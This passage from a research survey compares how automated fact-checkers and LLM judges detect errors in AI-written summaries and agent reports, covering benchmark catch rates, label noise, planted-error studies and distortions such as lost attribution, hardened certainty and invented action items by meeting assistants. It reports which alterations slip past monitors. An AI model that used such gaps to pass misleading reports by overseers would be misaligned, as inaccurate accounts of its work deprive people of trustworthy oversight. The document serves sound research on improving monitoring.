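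| WiCE (Wikipedia sentences) | 247 | 92.7% | 83.4% | 76.9% | 71.2% |
| Average of all 11 datasets | | 77.2% | 66.6% | 66.3% | 81.9% |

On average, GauntletScore misses almost a quarter of the unsupported claims, while each fast reader alone misses a third. Part of its advantage comes from being stricter, since it also accepts fewer supported claims (81.9%, against about 89% for the fast readers). The drawback is clearest on WiCE, where it rejects more than a quarter of the supported claims. In a sample of its mistakes there, it had often rejected a fair paraphrase or rejected a claim over a trivial missing detail.

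GauntletScore also has a rule that compares the numbers in a claim with those in the source. In the few cases it decided, it correctly rejected 29 unsupported claims and wrongly rejected 107 supported ones. These are about 0.45% of all unsupported claims and 0.47% of all supported ones, so the rule did no better than chance across the pooled test set. Its effect on the official score could differ because that score weights the datasets equally. Rounding and unit changes may explain some of the false alarms.

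### Long articles with one wrong detail

AggreFact-CNN is the part of the benchmark that most resembles an agent's report. Each item pairs a full news article with a summary of about three sentences, and the whole summary counts as one claim. A faulty summary usually has only one wrong detail. GauntletScore caught 33 of the 57 summaries marked as unsupported, while its two fast readers caught 21 and 19.

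With only 57 cases, the true rates are uncertain. A standard 95% interval is about 45% to 70% for 33 out of 57, and about 26% to 50% for 21 out of 57. The intervals overlap, but the gap of 12 is unlikely to be luck because both systems checked the same summaries. GauntletScore also rejected about 25 of the 501 supported summaries, so only 33 of its 58 flags (57%) were correct by the benchmark's labels.

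These errors are hard to catch partly because the surrounding words are correct. Godbole and Jia sorted claims by how many of their word pairs also appeared in the source. When claims from summaries and long answers copied heavily from the source, the checkers they tested, all from 2024 or earlier, caught only about half of the unsupported ones. The checkers also often rejected supported claims that used different words. Word overlap, which also misled ThinknCheck, seems to contribute to both kinds of mistake.

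Hobbs and Hinson found 15 AggreFact-CNN summaries that GauntletScore judged correctly and one of its fast readers did not. In eight of them, the difference came from reading the summary one sentence at a time, which isolated the wrong detail. The errors included two sides swapped, a wrong time or quantity, and a writer not named in the article. AI agents did this analysis, and no person checked it. Splitting summaries this way may also help explain why GauntletScore's lead over the fast readers is largest on the longest documents.

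But the slower, stronger model did nearly as well reading each summary whole. Its balanced accuracy was 75.0 on a sample of AggreFact-CNN, compared with 77.1 for GauntletScore on the same summaries. Over all 11 datasets the two were 0.4 points apart, well within the margin of error. So there is fairly good evidence that splitting summaries into claims works better than having a weaker model read them whole, but little evidence yet that it works better than having a stronger model do so.

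### How far to trust the human labels

All of these rates are accurate only if the annotators were right, which researchers have doubted for some time. *LLMs as Factual Reasoners* (2023) estimated that at least 6% of the labels in AggreFact, the source of two of the 11 datasets, were wrong. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) found errors in every dataset it examined from an older benchmark.

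Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, ran four language models on 1,749 claims from 14 datasets, including all 11 in LLM-AggreFact. They picked out 344 cases in which a model's verdict differed from the label and other models rated its explanation as sound, then read those cases themselves. They found that the label was wrong in 117, the model was clearly wrong in only 68, and the other 159 were ambiguous.

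Together the wrong and ambiguous labels made up 16% of the sample. Seo and colleagues had first removed many vague claims and chosen equal numbers of supported and unsupported ones, so this figure isn't an estimate for the whole benchmark. Some of the ambiguity would arise for any monitor of reports, such as when a number is 1,000 in the claim but 1000.3 in the document, or when a football club appears in the document under its nickname.

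Correcting the labels and dropping the ambiguous cases raised every model's score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 76 to 86 on F1 (which combines the share of errors caught with the share of flags that are correct, averaged here over both labels), and OpenAI's o1 went from 73 to 85. MiniCheck's rank fell from second to fifth out of nine. The corrected scores are probably somewhat too high, because Seo and colleagues reviewed only cases where a model's verdict differed from the label. An error that both the annotators and the models missed therefore stayed in the data labeled as a supported claim.

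The change was greatest in AggreFact-CNN, where the number of claims labeled as unsupported fell from 47 to 21. A perfect checker could therefore score well below 100% on the original labels. If the other 26 claims were really supported, it would flag only 21 of the original 47, or 45%, and its balanced accuracy would be about 72%. If the dataset's 12 ambiguous cases were among the 26 and counted as errors after all, its balanced accuracy would be about 85%. The five published leaders scored between 64 and 68 on this dataset and GauntletScore scored 76, so some of their apparent misses may be correct answers.

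Annotators also make the opposite mistake. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, asked whether people who label a whole summary apply the strict rule that one unsupported sentence makes the summary unfaithful. They had five open-weight language models judge every sentence, then took both the lowest and the average of each model's verdicts for each summary. If annotators follow the strict rule and the models are accurate enough, the human labels should match the lowest verdict better than the average.

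On two of the four benchmarks tested, the average matched better for all five models. On AggreFact-CNN, it matched better for only three, and by small margins. The test is also less reliable there. It is valid only if a model misjudges fewer than 17.5% of sentences. The measured rates were 12% to 16%, but they came from just 82 sentences, so the true rates could plausibly be above 20%.

An annotator labeled each sentence in 25 randomly chosen AggreFact-CNN summaries and found that 28% of the summaries mixed faithful and unfaithful sentences. In the benchmark's test set, only 10% of the summaries from this dataset are labeled "unsupported". The sample is small and the annotator may have been unusually strict, but the gap suggests that a fair number of "supported" summaries contain an error.

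Labels on single sentences have the same problem. Zhang and colleagues took 10,270 summary sentences that people had already labeled, nearly half of them from TofuEval, which supplies two of LLM-AggreFact's datasets. They used FActScore's prompt to split each sentence into about five smaller claims and repeated the test. In all ten comparisons, the average of the verdicts on a sentence's claims matched the human labels better than the lowest verdict did. Some of this difference may come from the models' false alarms, which affect the lowest verdict more than the average.

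Among sentences that people had labeled faithful, 13.9% in TofuEval and 9.8% in MSumBench contained a claim that all five models rejected. Zhang and colleagues checked ten of these sentences from each dataset and confirmed an error in four from TofuEval and five from MSumBench. If those proportions held for all the rejected sentences, about one in twenty sentences labeled faithful would contain an error, not counting errors that the five models did not all flag. In the other 11 of the 20 sentences checked, the unanimous flag was wrong or at least unconfirmed.

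The confirmed errors look very much like subtle misrepresentation:

- A sentence cites Resolution 20-0386, but the source has 21-0386.
- A recommendation to approve a plan for housing becomes a statement that the city will provide the land.
- Drug concentrations that apply to two particular laboratory systems appear without that condition.
- A chair's announcement that "the ayes have it" becomes unanimous support.

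The two kinds of label error distort a catch rate differently. When annotators mark a sound summary as unsupported, a checker that rightly accepts it is counted as missing an error, so the measured catch rate is too low. When annotators overlook an error, the catch rate excludes it, and a checker that finds it is counted as raising a false alarm. The overlooked errors are probably subtler than the ones annotators noticed. GauntletScore's 77.2% catch rate may therefore be too low for clear errors and too high for subtle errors in an agent's report.

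## Which small alterations are missed when errors are planted

Researchers can avoid disputes over labels by planting the errors themselves. They make one change that makes a correct text false, such as replacing "14 of 16" with "15 of 16" in the report on Priya's message, and see whether the checker's verdict changes.

Planting errors to see whether they are caught began in research on summaries, and researchers now also do it with agent runs. Gharsallah and colleagues trace part of the method's history. In GO FIGURE (2021), researchers added increasing numbers of errors to summaries and tested whether the summaries' scores fell. ROUGE, a metric based on shared words, sometimes scored the more damaged summary higher. In SummEdits, a 2023 benchmark by Laban and others, models make fine-grained judgments about whether an edited summary is still consistent with its document. BUMP, also from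 2023, contains 889 pairs of summaries that differ by a single error. People wrote the errors because model-written ones had turned out to be systematically different. FBI, a 2024 benchmark, contains 2,400 damaged answers in 22 categories, and language-model judges missed the damage in more than half of them on average.

### One error in each of 239 meeting answers

A test from Microsoft gave a much better result. *Evaluation-as-Search* (Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues, 2026) describes MARC, a judge for AI assistants that answer questions about meetings. MARC is OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with a detailed scoring guide. It reads the meeting transcript, the question and the answer, then scores the answer's faithfulness and completeness separately from 1 to 5. An answer fails if either score is 3 or lower.

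The 20 transcripts came from product design meetings, research groups and parliamentary sessions, and each had between 133 and 1,831 speaking turns. From each one, Khairy and colleagues took 10 to 14 answers that MARC had scored 4 or 5 on both scales. They had GPT-5.2 put one error into each answer and quote the transcript passage that contradicted it. A program confirmed that the quoted passage was in the transcript. MARC then scored the altered answers and gave 219 of the 239 a failing score.

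| Planted error | Answers | Caught | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong order or time of events | 12 | 12 | 100% |
| Wrong speaker | 95 | 93 | 97.9% |
| Reversed claim | 58 | 55 | 94.8% |
| Invented detail | 18 | 15 | 83.3% |
| Changed number | 56 | 44 | 78.6% |
| All | 239 | 219 | 91.6% |

The gap between speaker swaps and number changes is too large to be luck. The 95% interval is about 93% to 99% for speaker swaps and 66% to 87% for number changes. There are too few invented details to rank them confidently, and their interval runs from 61% to 94%.

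The paper's table and text disagree about the 20 misses. The table implies that 12 were changed numbers and three were reversals, while the text reports 14 changed numbers and one reversal. The catch rate for changed numbers is therefore 79% by the table or 75% by the text, and they are the hardest type to catch either way.

All 20 missed answers scored 4, one point above the threshold. Khairy and colleagues infer that the alterations lowered MARC's scores, but not enough to fail the answers. That may be true of some, but an answer needed only a 4 to enter the test, so others may already have scored 4 before they were altered. Failing every answer with a 4 would catch all 20, but it would also fail an unknown number of correct answers.

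The selection also hides false alarms, because every original had already passed MARC and the paper doesn't report a second scoring of the unaltered answers. If MARC sometimes fails a correct answer on a second reading, some of the 219 catches may be false alarms. Without the rate of such failures, readers can't calculate the paired discrimination.

GPT-5.2 planted the errors and was also the model behind MARC, which scored them. A model asked to invent an error may well choose one it would find easy to spot. MARC did somewhat worse on a separate set of 90 answers from six other meetings, for which three judges from another model family (Claude Sonnet 4) set the correct ratings. It caught 81% of the failing answers in that set, and 85% of its flags were correct. The set also contained answers that were cut short or too vague, so the lower rate may partly reflect different faults.

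Of the alterations to Priya's message, the changed number, the changed speaker and the invented check have rough counterparts in the Microsoft test, but the softened request and the dropped condition do not.

### Altered steps in mathematical solutions

Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C2-Faith*, did run their judges on the unaltered texts. These were 450 solutions to competition mathematics problems, and people had marked every step of each solution as correct. A language model then rewrote one step from the middle of each solution so that it still looked plausible but no longer followed from the earlier steps. The judges were GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model.

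In one experiment the judge saw the solution up to the altered step and had to decide whether that step followed. In the other it saw the whole solution and had to find the faulty step, if there was one.

| Judge and task | Altered texts flagged | Unaltered texts flagged | Paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, one step | 82.7% | 11.4% | +0.71 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, one step | 94.7% | 29.6% | +0.65 |
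| o4-mini, one step | 92.0% | 10.4% | +0.82 |
| GPT-4.1, whole solution | 89.3% | 54.9% | +0.34 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, whole solution | 88.4% | 49.3% | +0.39 |
| o4-mini, whole solution | 94.2% | 40.4% | +0.54 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 has the highest catch rate on single steps but the lowest paired discrimination. On whole solutions, each of the three judges flagged 40% to 55% of the solutions with no errors. They also often blamed the wrong step, naming the right one in only 56% to 68% of the altered solutions. On average, the step they named came before the altered one, perhaps because they stopped at the first step that looked suspicious.

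Mittal and Arike broke down o4-mini's results on single steps by type of edit. It caught 93% of swapped numbers and 95% of swapped operators, such as a plus sign turned into a minus. It did worst on moderate rewrites, which changed much of the wording but kept the topic. It caught 30 of those 37 (81%), a small enough sample that chance may account for some of the difference. The steps it missed contained fewer mathematical symbols than the ones it caught. A judge can compare symbols exactly with the previous line, while a sentence such as "we can now cancel the common factor" can sound right even when it is false.

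Position mattered too. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini caught more of the altered steps that came late in a solution, while DeepSeek-V3.1's rate stayed roughly flat.

The three judges often missed different steps, and Mittal and Arike suggest that combining them could raise detection above 98%. But if a flag from any one judge were enough to raise an alarm, the combined false alarm rate would be at least as high as that of the worst judge, which is 30% on single steps.

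The same study also tested omissions by deleting steps and asking the judges to rate how complete the reasoning was, from 0 to 4. After 70% of the middle steps were removed, the average ratings were still between 2.9 and 3.3. As a reference, GPT-4.1 gave an average of 2.2 when it could see the full solution and the list of deleted steps. The exact size of the judges' error is uncertain because the reference ratings come from a model rather than people. Still, a judge that overlooks so many missing steps seems unlikely to catch a single missing condition.

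### Reversed links between true events

In *InFi-Check* (Bai, Si and colleagues, 2026), language models wrote accurate 100 to 200 word summaries of news and encyclopedia articles, and then made altered copies by planting one of nine kinds of error in each. The test set has 252 accurate summaries and 267 altered ones.

The paper's main scores measure whether a model names the right type of error, which is harder than noticing that something is wrong. The paper also reports how often each model labeled an altered account as error-free. GPT-4o did this for 18 of the 30 accounts with a reversed link between two events, but for only 10 of the other 237 altered accounts. DeepSeek-V3.2 missed 15 of the 30 reversed links, and OpenAI's o3 missed 11. None of the three models labeled any of the 38 accounts with an invented detail as error-free.

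To reverse a link, the model kept both events but swapped their order in time or their roles as cause and effect. For example, "the team held the release because two endpoints failed" would become "two endpoints failed because the team held the release." Every name, number and event still matches the source, so a checker that looks for each one separately will find them all.

### Why the hardest edit differs between studies

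Changed numbers were the hardest edit to detect in the meeting answers but among the easier ones in the mathematical solutions. A judge can often recompute a number in a solution from the line before it. In a meeting transcript, it may have to find the one turn where someone gave the figure, and a wrong figure usually looks as plausible as the right one.

The type of verdict probably matters as well. Mittal and Arike asked for a yes or no on a single step. MARC scores a whole answer, so one wrong digit in an otherwise good answer may lower the score by only a point.

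The studies also use similar names for different edits. In the Microsoft test, a reversed claim is one the model negated or inverted, so the transcript contains the opposite. In InFi-Check, a reversed link leaves both events true and changes only the relation between them. MARC caught all 12 timing errors in the Microsoft test, which are closer to InFi-Check's reversed links. But 12 is a small number, GPT-5.2 is a newer model than GPT-4o, and each answer came with a question that indicated what to check.

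Results also depend on which model plants the errors. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet planted the original InFi-Check errors. When Bai and colleagues built a second test set with errors from DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-4o's average accuracy at naming the type of error (or its absence) fell from 65% to 44%, and o3's fell from 61% to 45%. Even the two checkers they had trained for the task dropped by about 10 points. MARC's 91.6% might therefore have been quite different if another model had planted the errors.

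Gharsallah and colleagues altered 100 reference answers in four stages, adding more errors at each stage, and measured how closely a checker's score tracked the increase in errors. They didn't compare types of edit. The six judges they prompted, all open-weight models with at most 70 billion parameters, had correlations of −0.62 to −0.74, where −1 would be a perfect match. Methods that split an answer into claims reached −0.82 to −0.87.

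This test favors methods that split a text into claims, because their scores depend on how many claims match the reference, and each stage of damage makes more claims wrong. It is also weak evidence of how well a method detects single errors, because the method's score can fall steadily over four stages and still be above the pass mark after the first.

### What happens inside a judge when a word changes

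A judge could miss an altered number because it never registers the change, or because it registers it but gives it little weight. *Beyond Scores* (Vasava and Jiang, 2026) studied how an alteration affects the internal computation of two small judges, Themis (8 billion parameters) and Prometheus (7 billion), which both process text in 32 layers. GPT-4o made one small alteration to each of many news summaries, such as swapping a name, changing a number, replacing a word with its opposite or using the wrong tense.

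Vasava and Jiang ran a judge on an altered summary, but at one layer and one position in the text they replaced its internal values with those from the run on the original. If the rating recovered, that spot had carried information about the alteration. They measured the recovery as

effect = (rating after replacement − rating of altered text) / (rating of original − rating of altered text)

Suppose the original scores 4.5, the altered summary scores 2.5, and the replacement raises the score to 4.0. The effect is (4.0 − 2.5) / (4.5 − 2.5) = 0.75, so the replacement recovered three-quarters of the loss.

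In both judges, the alteration first had an effect in the earliest layers, at the changed word. Middle layers then passed the information to the end of the prompt, where the judge produces its rating. The rating became readable only in the late layers, at layer 26 in Themis and layer 25 in Prometheus.

All eight kinds of alteration followed much the same route but received different ratings. Themis mostly rated summaries 2 for a swapped name or an opposite meaning, 4 for a wrong tense, and 3 for the rest, including a changed number. Prometheus gave a 1 for swapped names and opposite meanings but a 4 for most of the others. With MARC's threshold, Prometheus would pass most of those others even though the alteration had changed its rating.

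Some of MARC's misses may therefore have been errors it detected but didn't penalize enough, in which case a stricter scoring guide might help. The evidence is indirect, though. Vasava and Jiang kept only the pairs in which the rating changed, so their results don't cover alterations that left it unchanged, and both judges are probably far smaller than GPT-5.2.

### Why natural errors may be harder to catch

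MARC caught 91.6% of the planted errors, while the best system tested on AggreFact-CNN caught 58% of the natural errors in that dataset's news summaries. These figures come from different checkers and texts, and many of the AggreFact-CNN labels are doubtful, so we can't use the gap to measure how much harder natural errors are to catch.

Bai and colleagues offer a better comparison because they ran the same checkers on planted and natural errors. The natural errors come from FRANK, a collection of news summaries by older models in which people marked the mistakes. FactCG and ClearCheck, like MiniCheck, are small models trained for fact-checking.

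| Checker | Balanced accuracy, planted errors | Balanced accuracy, natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.0% | 76.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 89.0% | 78.2% |
| o3 | 87.3% | 76.0% |
| FactCG | 87.6% | 66.7% |
| ClearCheck | 81.4% | 70.2% |
| MiniCheck | 68.4% | 70.8% |

Five of the six monitors did worse on natural errors than on planted ones, by 11 to 21 points. MiniCheck is the exception, perhaps because it works best on single sentences and the accounts with planted errors are long. Some of the gap probably comes from mistakes in the human labels, which affect natural errors much more than planted ones.

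The mix of errors is also different. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (Deng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) asked six models to write short summaries answering questions about 16 recent novels, each about 100,000 tokens long. Of the errors in these summaries, 95% were unsupported additions and 5% distorted something in the book. Wrong names, numbers and pronouns made up less than half of the distortions, or about 2% of all errors. In the Microsoft test, speaker swaps and number changes made up 63% of the errors and invented details 8%.

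The 95% figure is probably too high, because GPT-4o sorted the errors by comparing each summary with one section of about 4,000 tokens, so it could have counted a true detail from elsewhere in the novel as unsupported. Still, additions seem to be far more common among natural errors than in most planted sets.

The different mix of errors explains only a small part of the gap. If 95% of the errors in the Microsoft test had been invented details, and MARC had caught each type at the same rate, it would have caught 84% of errors overall (0.95 × 83.3% + 0.05 × 92.3%).

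But the invented details in that test were unusually easy to check, because GPT-5.2 had to quote a passage that contradicted every error. Most natural additions have no such passage, so a judge has to search the whole transcript and find no support for one before rejecting it. The meeting assistants' own errors were often even less clear-cut, such as a confident paraphrase of a vague remark.

A planted error can also clash with the text around it. In one example from Gharsallah and colleagues, the altered answer dates the adoption of the Declaration of Independence to August 5, 1776, instead of July 4, but still calls the holiday the Fourth of July and places Congress's vote for independence "two days earlier, on July 2". A judge could catch that error without any source. An agent that misreads a number, however, will probably write the rest of its report to match.

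Quality checks can remove the subtlest planted errors before the test begins. Bai and colleagues kept an altered account only if GPT-4.1 confirmed that it contained the intended error. The labels were very clean, and people who reviewed 120 of the altered accounts found no mistakes. But the check would discard a real error that GPT-4.1 couldn't detect.

Training experiments suggest that learning to catch planted errors doesn't necessarily help a model catch natural ones. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, was trained on thousands of texts with and without planted errors, labeled only "hallucinated" or "no error". Its balanced accuracy on planted errors rose from 51% to 83%, but its accuracy on FRANK's natural errors stayed at 72%. When it was trained on the same texts with evidence, error types, explanations and corrections, its accuracy on the natural errors rose to 81%.

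## Changes to who said something and how firmly

Most of the planted errors in these tests altered the account of what happened. A report can also get every event and figure right but misstate who said something or how firmly they said it. The table shows four such reports on Priya's message, in which she gave the count of 14 out of 16 and asked the team to hold the release until the two failures were explained.

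| Alteration | The agent's report | Contradicts the message? | Follows from the message? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost attribution | "14 of 16 endpoints passed, and the release should wait until the two failures are explained." | No | No, because Priya could be wrong |
| Request becomes a decision | "The team has decided to hold the release until the two failures are explained." | No | No |
| Vanished actor | "Someone has asked the team to hold the release until the two failures are explained." | No | Yes |
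| Dropped condition | "Priya has asked the team to hold the release." | No | Yes |

A test for contradiction accepts all four reports. A test for entailment should reject the two that claim more than Priya did, but it may accept the report that omits her name if the monitor gives the test only the text of her message, because "14 of 16 endpoints passed" matches that text word for word.

Even when the name is included, a model may treat what somebody said as fact. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, describes a 2019 test by Ross and Pavlick with 1,500 sentence pairs and 137 verbs such as "said" and "knows". Both people and BERT tended to take the statement after the verb as true. *Exploring Transitivity in Neural NLI Models through Veridicality* (2021) notes that people do this even with "believed", which doesn't guarantee that the statement is true. De Santis, Bonetti and colleagues (2026),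 in *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information*, tested newer models on sentences such as "Jordan heard Bob was looking for her". In early trials, several models judged correctly only about 65% of the time whether a text asserts a statement of this kind.

Removing the attribution from a claim can change what the next reader, human or model, concludes. Jhang gave 15 model setups a short scenario and a hypothesis, then one new sentence that made the hypothesis more or less likely. On average, the new sentence moved the models' probabilities 16 to 29 points in the expected direction. In 13 of the 15 setups, the shift was 2 to 9 points smaller when the sentence began "Someone said that" than when the prompt presented it as something the model had learned. Nobody knows how large the difference should be, but most of the models gave hearsay less weight, which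 they can't do if an earlier agent has removed the attribution.

A monitor that ignores attribution can also raise false alarms. Rodrigues (2026), in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, had three agents plan a trip and gave the booking agent the wrong destination. When the agents could read each other's messages, the average share of facts that a judge flagged as wrong rose from 29% to 55%. The judge had mostly counted accurate reports of a teammate's mistake as new mistakes, rather than detecting an error that had spread through the team. Three other judges labeled each fact as asserted wrongly, attributed to somebody else, asserted correctly or absent. Of 50 messages from the booking agent's teammates, 49 attributed the wrong city to another agent or source, and none asserted it. A monitor could use the same four labels as a simple remedy, although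 no person has checked the judges' labels yet and later trials with other judges gave mixed results.

### Six distortions in retold news

Park and colleagues released ReTold-2k, a collection for studying these changes, in October 2026. Small models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic rewrote 2,000 news articles, both as plain summaries and as short stories told by an assigned narrator, such as a victim, a neighbor or a journalist. Two models from families other than the writer's judged each text, since models tend to rate their own work leniently.

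Each judge model checked for six types of distortion and quoted the passages behind every finding. It also marked whether the narrator's viewpoint justified each distortion. For example, a victim narrating the events can fairly leave out what they could not have known. Summaries have no narrator, so every distortion in a summary counted as unjustified. The rates below are averages over the three judge models.

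| Distortion | Example | Summaries | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim laundering | "Police said" disappears and the claim becomes plain fact | 44.9% | 34.0% |
| Selective omission | The text drops important content that it had room for | 43.7% | 32.9% |
| Invented addition | The text adds facts or opinions that the article lacks | 41.7% | 54.6% |
| Causal fading | "Died from the shelling" becomes "there was shelling, and there were deaths" | 2.4% | 16.9% |
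| Vanishing actor | "The army burned the village" becomes "the village burned" | 1.4% | 8.3% |
| Role reversal | The perpetrator takes the victim's place | 0.0% | 1.2% |

For agents' reports, the summaries are the better guide, and judges found lost attribution in 44.9% of them. The rate of harmful cases is probably much lower. Park and colleagues wanted to protect contested claims, but they prompted judges to flag any attributed claim restated as fact, so a summary that gives the time of a fire without "police said" would count. The three judges also differed widely in strictness, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points.

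Summaries rarely left out who did something or made its cause less clear, so most of these changes seem to come from the freedom of the story form. Two judges agreed that responsibility was distorted in 6.4% of the stories but only 0.4% of the summaries.

A contradiction check also reveals little about whether a story distorts responsibility. Among stories that passed the claim-by-claim check, at least one judge found such a distortion in 34%, but two judges found one in only 4.8%. The estimated share that slipped past the check therefore depends heavily on how many judges have to agree.

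Park and colleagues also used a program with fixed rules, rather than a judge, to count certain words and phrases. Phrases such as "according to" appeared 0.65 times per hundred words in the summaries and 0.28 times in the stories. Words that link a cause to its effect fell from 0.12 per hundred in the summaries to 0.05 in the stories. These counts support the judges' finding that stories lose more information about causes, but they can't show whether any particular loss matters.

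A rule that flags passive verbs with no actor, such as "the village was burned", would have flagged the wrong texts, because these made up 11.6% of the verbs in the articles and only 5.9% in the stories. One article reports the arrest of a man who allegedly raped his former partner. In the story version, the man invites her to his home and then the conversation "escalated into an alleged sexual assault". The verbs are all active, but the subject of "escalated" is the conversation rather than the man.

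### Whether there is a right answer

When two judges disagree, one may be wrong, or the question may have no settled answer. Three ReTold-2k researchers relabeled 50 cases on which the model judges disagreed, without seeing the judges' verdicts or each other's labels.

In 32 of these cases the judges had disagreed about whether the text contained a distortion at all. The researchers were unanimous on 13, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.38, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the other 18 cases both judges had found a distortion but disagreed about whether the narrator's viewpoint justified it. The researchers were unanimous on only two, and their agreement was −0.07, slightly worse than chance. One researcher accepted 15 of the 18 changes as justified, while another accepted two.

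These were 50 of the hardest cases, so agreement on ordinary ones is probably better. Whether a text has lost an actor or a source still seems to have a clear answer more often than whether the loss is acceptable. A reader can look for the missing words, but whether they matter depends on what the text is for. The purpose of an agent's report is clearer than that of a story told by a neighbor, and a team could settle more of it in advance, for example by requiring reports to name whoever made each request or objection. The monitor would then only have to check whether the name is there.

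The model judges disagreed most about blame. Pairs of judges split on 66% of the judgments about responsibility that involved a perpetrator, compared with 3% of the rest. The real difference is probably smaller, because judges recorded whom a distortion affected only when they found one, so the rest must be mostly texts in which neither judge found anything. When a distortion concerned the perpetrator and had a clear direction, it reduced that person's responsibility 67% of the time.

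### Tentative statements that become certain

Language models also change how sure a statement sounds. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five models to rewrite single sentences from scientific papers and chest X-ray reports. One X-ray report says the outline of the heart "appears top normal in size", and a rewritten version says the heart is a normal size.

To measure these shifts, they showed a judge (GPT-5.4 mini) the original and the rewritten sentence as "Text A" and "Text B" and asked which was more certain, on a five-point scale. They then asked again with the order reversed and counted the pair as a tie if the two answers picked different sentences. Older BERT models that score one text at a time worked less well, partly because they rated almost everything as highly certain. A monitor meant to catch softened or hardened claims should therefore probably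 compare the report directly with its source.

| Task | Rewrites that changed certainty, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase a scientific finding | 37.5% to 64.0% |
| Rewrite a scientific finding as news | 44.3% to 75.3% |
| Paraphrase a sentence from an X-ray report | 24.3% to 38.3% |
| Simplify a sentence from an X-ray report for a patient | 12.5% to 26.8% |

Most of the models raised certainty about 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. On whole abstracts of scientific papers, increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases, though fewer claims changed (15% to 25%). Nobody has properly tested the judge on long texts.

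Entailment checks should catch hardened claims more reliably than softened ones, because "X causes Y" doesn't follow from "X may cause Y". Real entailment models may still miss hardened claims, since they tend to infer that a claim is true from a report that someone made it.

Repeated rewriting can make these changes more common. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of X-ray sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. The scientific sentences changed mostly in the first round. An agent that keeps summarizing its own notes during a long run is doing something similar, but this study didn't test that.

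Telling the models to keep the meaning, add nothing and preserve the certainty cut the share of paraphrases of scientific findings that changed the certainty from 51% to 40%. Increases and decreases in certainty became about equally common, so the bias was mostly gone, but individual errors were still frequent.

Small shifts in certainty may have no right answer either. When 129 people compared pairs of these sentences, their agreement was only about 0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The judge matched the average opinion better than a typical person did (a correlation of 0.47 compared with 0.34), so it is a reasonable substitute for a crowd but not reliable on a single sentence. People agree more when the changes are clear. Three of the researchers reached an agreement of about 0.74 on sentences that a model had rewritten to be more or less certain.

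### What meeting assistants get wrong

AI meeting assistants often make errors of this kind on their own. When Khairy and colleagues built their test questions for meetings, they collected 1,049 answers that their judge, MARC, had failed. The answers came from three OpenAI models, and a language model sorted the failures into eight types.

| Failure | What the assistant did | Share |
|---|---|---|
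| Overconfident paraphrase | Turned a vague remark into a definite claim | 27.3% |
| Unjustified quantification | Gave an exact count or a "complete" list without support | 16.9% |
| Speaker misattribution | Credited a statement to the wrong person | 16.0% |
| Overstated finality | Presented a tentative discussion as a decision | 13.4% |
| Invented action items | Assigned a task or deadline that nobody had set | 10.4% |
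| False order of events | Invented or reversed who spoke first or when | 8.6% |
| Mischaracterized intent | Gave a speaker the wrong reason for a view | 4.0% |
| Unsupported list of participants | Named or counted people without support | 3.3% |

Overconfident paraphrase, speaker misattribution and overstated finality together make up 57% of the failures. A report that misrepresented Priya's message in these ways would say that the team has decided to hold the release, when only one person has asked for it.

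Better models still made these errors, but less often. GPT-4.1-mini failed on 15.3% of the questions, and 19.5% of its failures were misattributions, so it named the wrong speaker in about 3% of its answers. By the same calculation, GPT-5.2-chat, the strongest of the three models, did so in about 0.6%. Overconfident paraphrase fell proportionally less, from about 4.3% of answers to 1.5%. Invented action items made up a larger share of GPT-5.2-chat's failures than of GPT-4.1-mini's (15.8%, compared with 9.9%).

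These rates come from questions that a search program aimed at the assistants' weak points, so ordinary users would probably see fewer failures. However, the list includes only failures that MARC detected. MARC detected nearly all of the planted speaker swaps, but nobody planted overconfident paraphrases or premature decisions, so its detection rate for those is unknown and they could be more common than the table shows.

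*Not Wrong, But Untrue* (Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos, 2025), a small study of research tools for journalists, found much the same pattern. It tested ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM with questions about up to 300 documents on the legal fight over TikTok. Twelve of the 40 answers contained at least one unsupported statement. The tools often described a document's purpose or audience without evidence, or presented an opinion as fact. Few of the errors involved invented names or numbers.

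Hagar and colleagues call the second habit attribution drift. In one case, a tool turned a senator's opinion at a hearing into an undisputed statement about TikTok's dangers. Sometimes a tool hedged with "is seen as" without saying who saw it that way. That phrase would pass a check for overconfidence, but a reader still can't judge the source. The paper shows that attribution drift occurs in real products but not how often, because one person labeled all the answers and the paper doesn't count these cases separately.

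### Checking quotations by matching the words

Direct quotations are easier to check, because the quoted words should appear in the source. A program extracts each quotation and searches the source for the same words in the same order, ignoring capitalization and punctuation. This needs no language model and gives the same result every time. If a report quotes Priya as writing "15 of 16 endpoints passed" and those words aren't in the source, the search fails and the monitor flags the quotation.

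In *Humanized but Still True?*, Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026) used this rule to audit "humanizers", tools that reword machine-written text so that detectors will mistake it for human writing. The source texts contained 15 quoted passages of three words or more, and none of the 11 commercial tools reproduced more than four of them exactly.

Nine of the 15 passages weren't anybody's speech, so that result is less serious than it sounds. They included sample lines for asking for a promotion and a term in quotation marks, and rewording those need not make a text false. The results from an open model with 12 billion parameters are more troubling. Its prompt required it to leave every quotation unchanged, and it kept at least 97% of the names and numbers in texts from US federal agencies. Yet each of the four versions tested changed or dropped 12 to 14 of the 18 quoted passages, 13 of which were statements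 by named people. Humanizers are meant to reword text, so an ordinary agent would probably alter fewer quotations. But a monitor that checked only names and numbers would have missed nearly all of these changes.

Exact matching treats changing "did not" to "didn't" as an alteration. That is right for a quotation, though such a change will rarely mislead anyone. A line break or formatting code in the middle of a transcript sentence could also keep a faithful quotation from matching.

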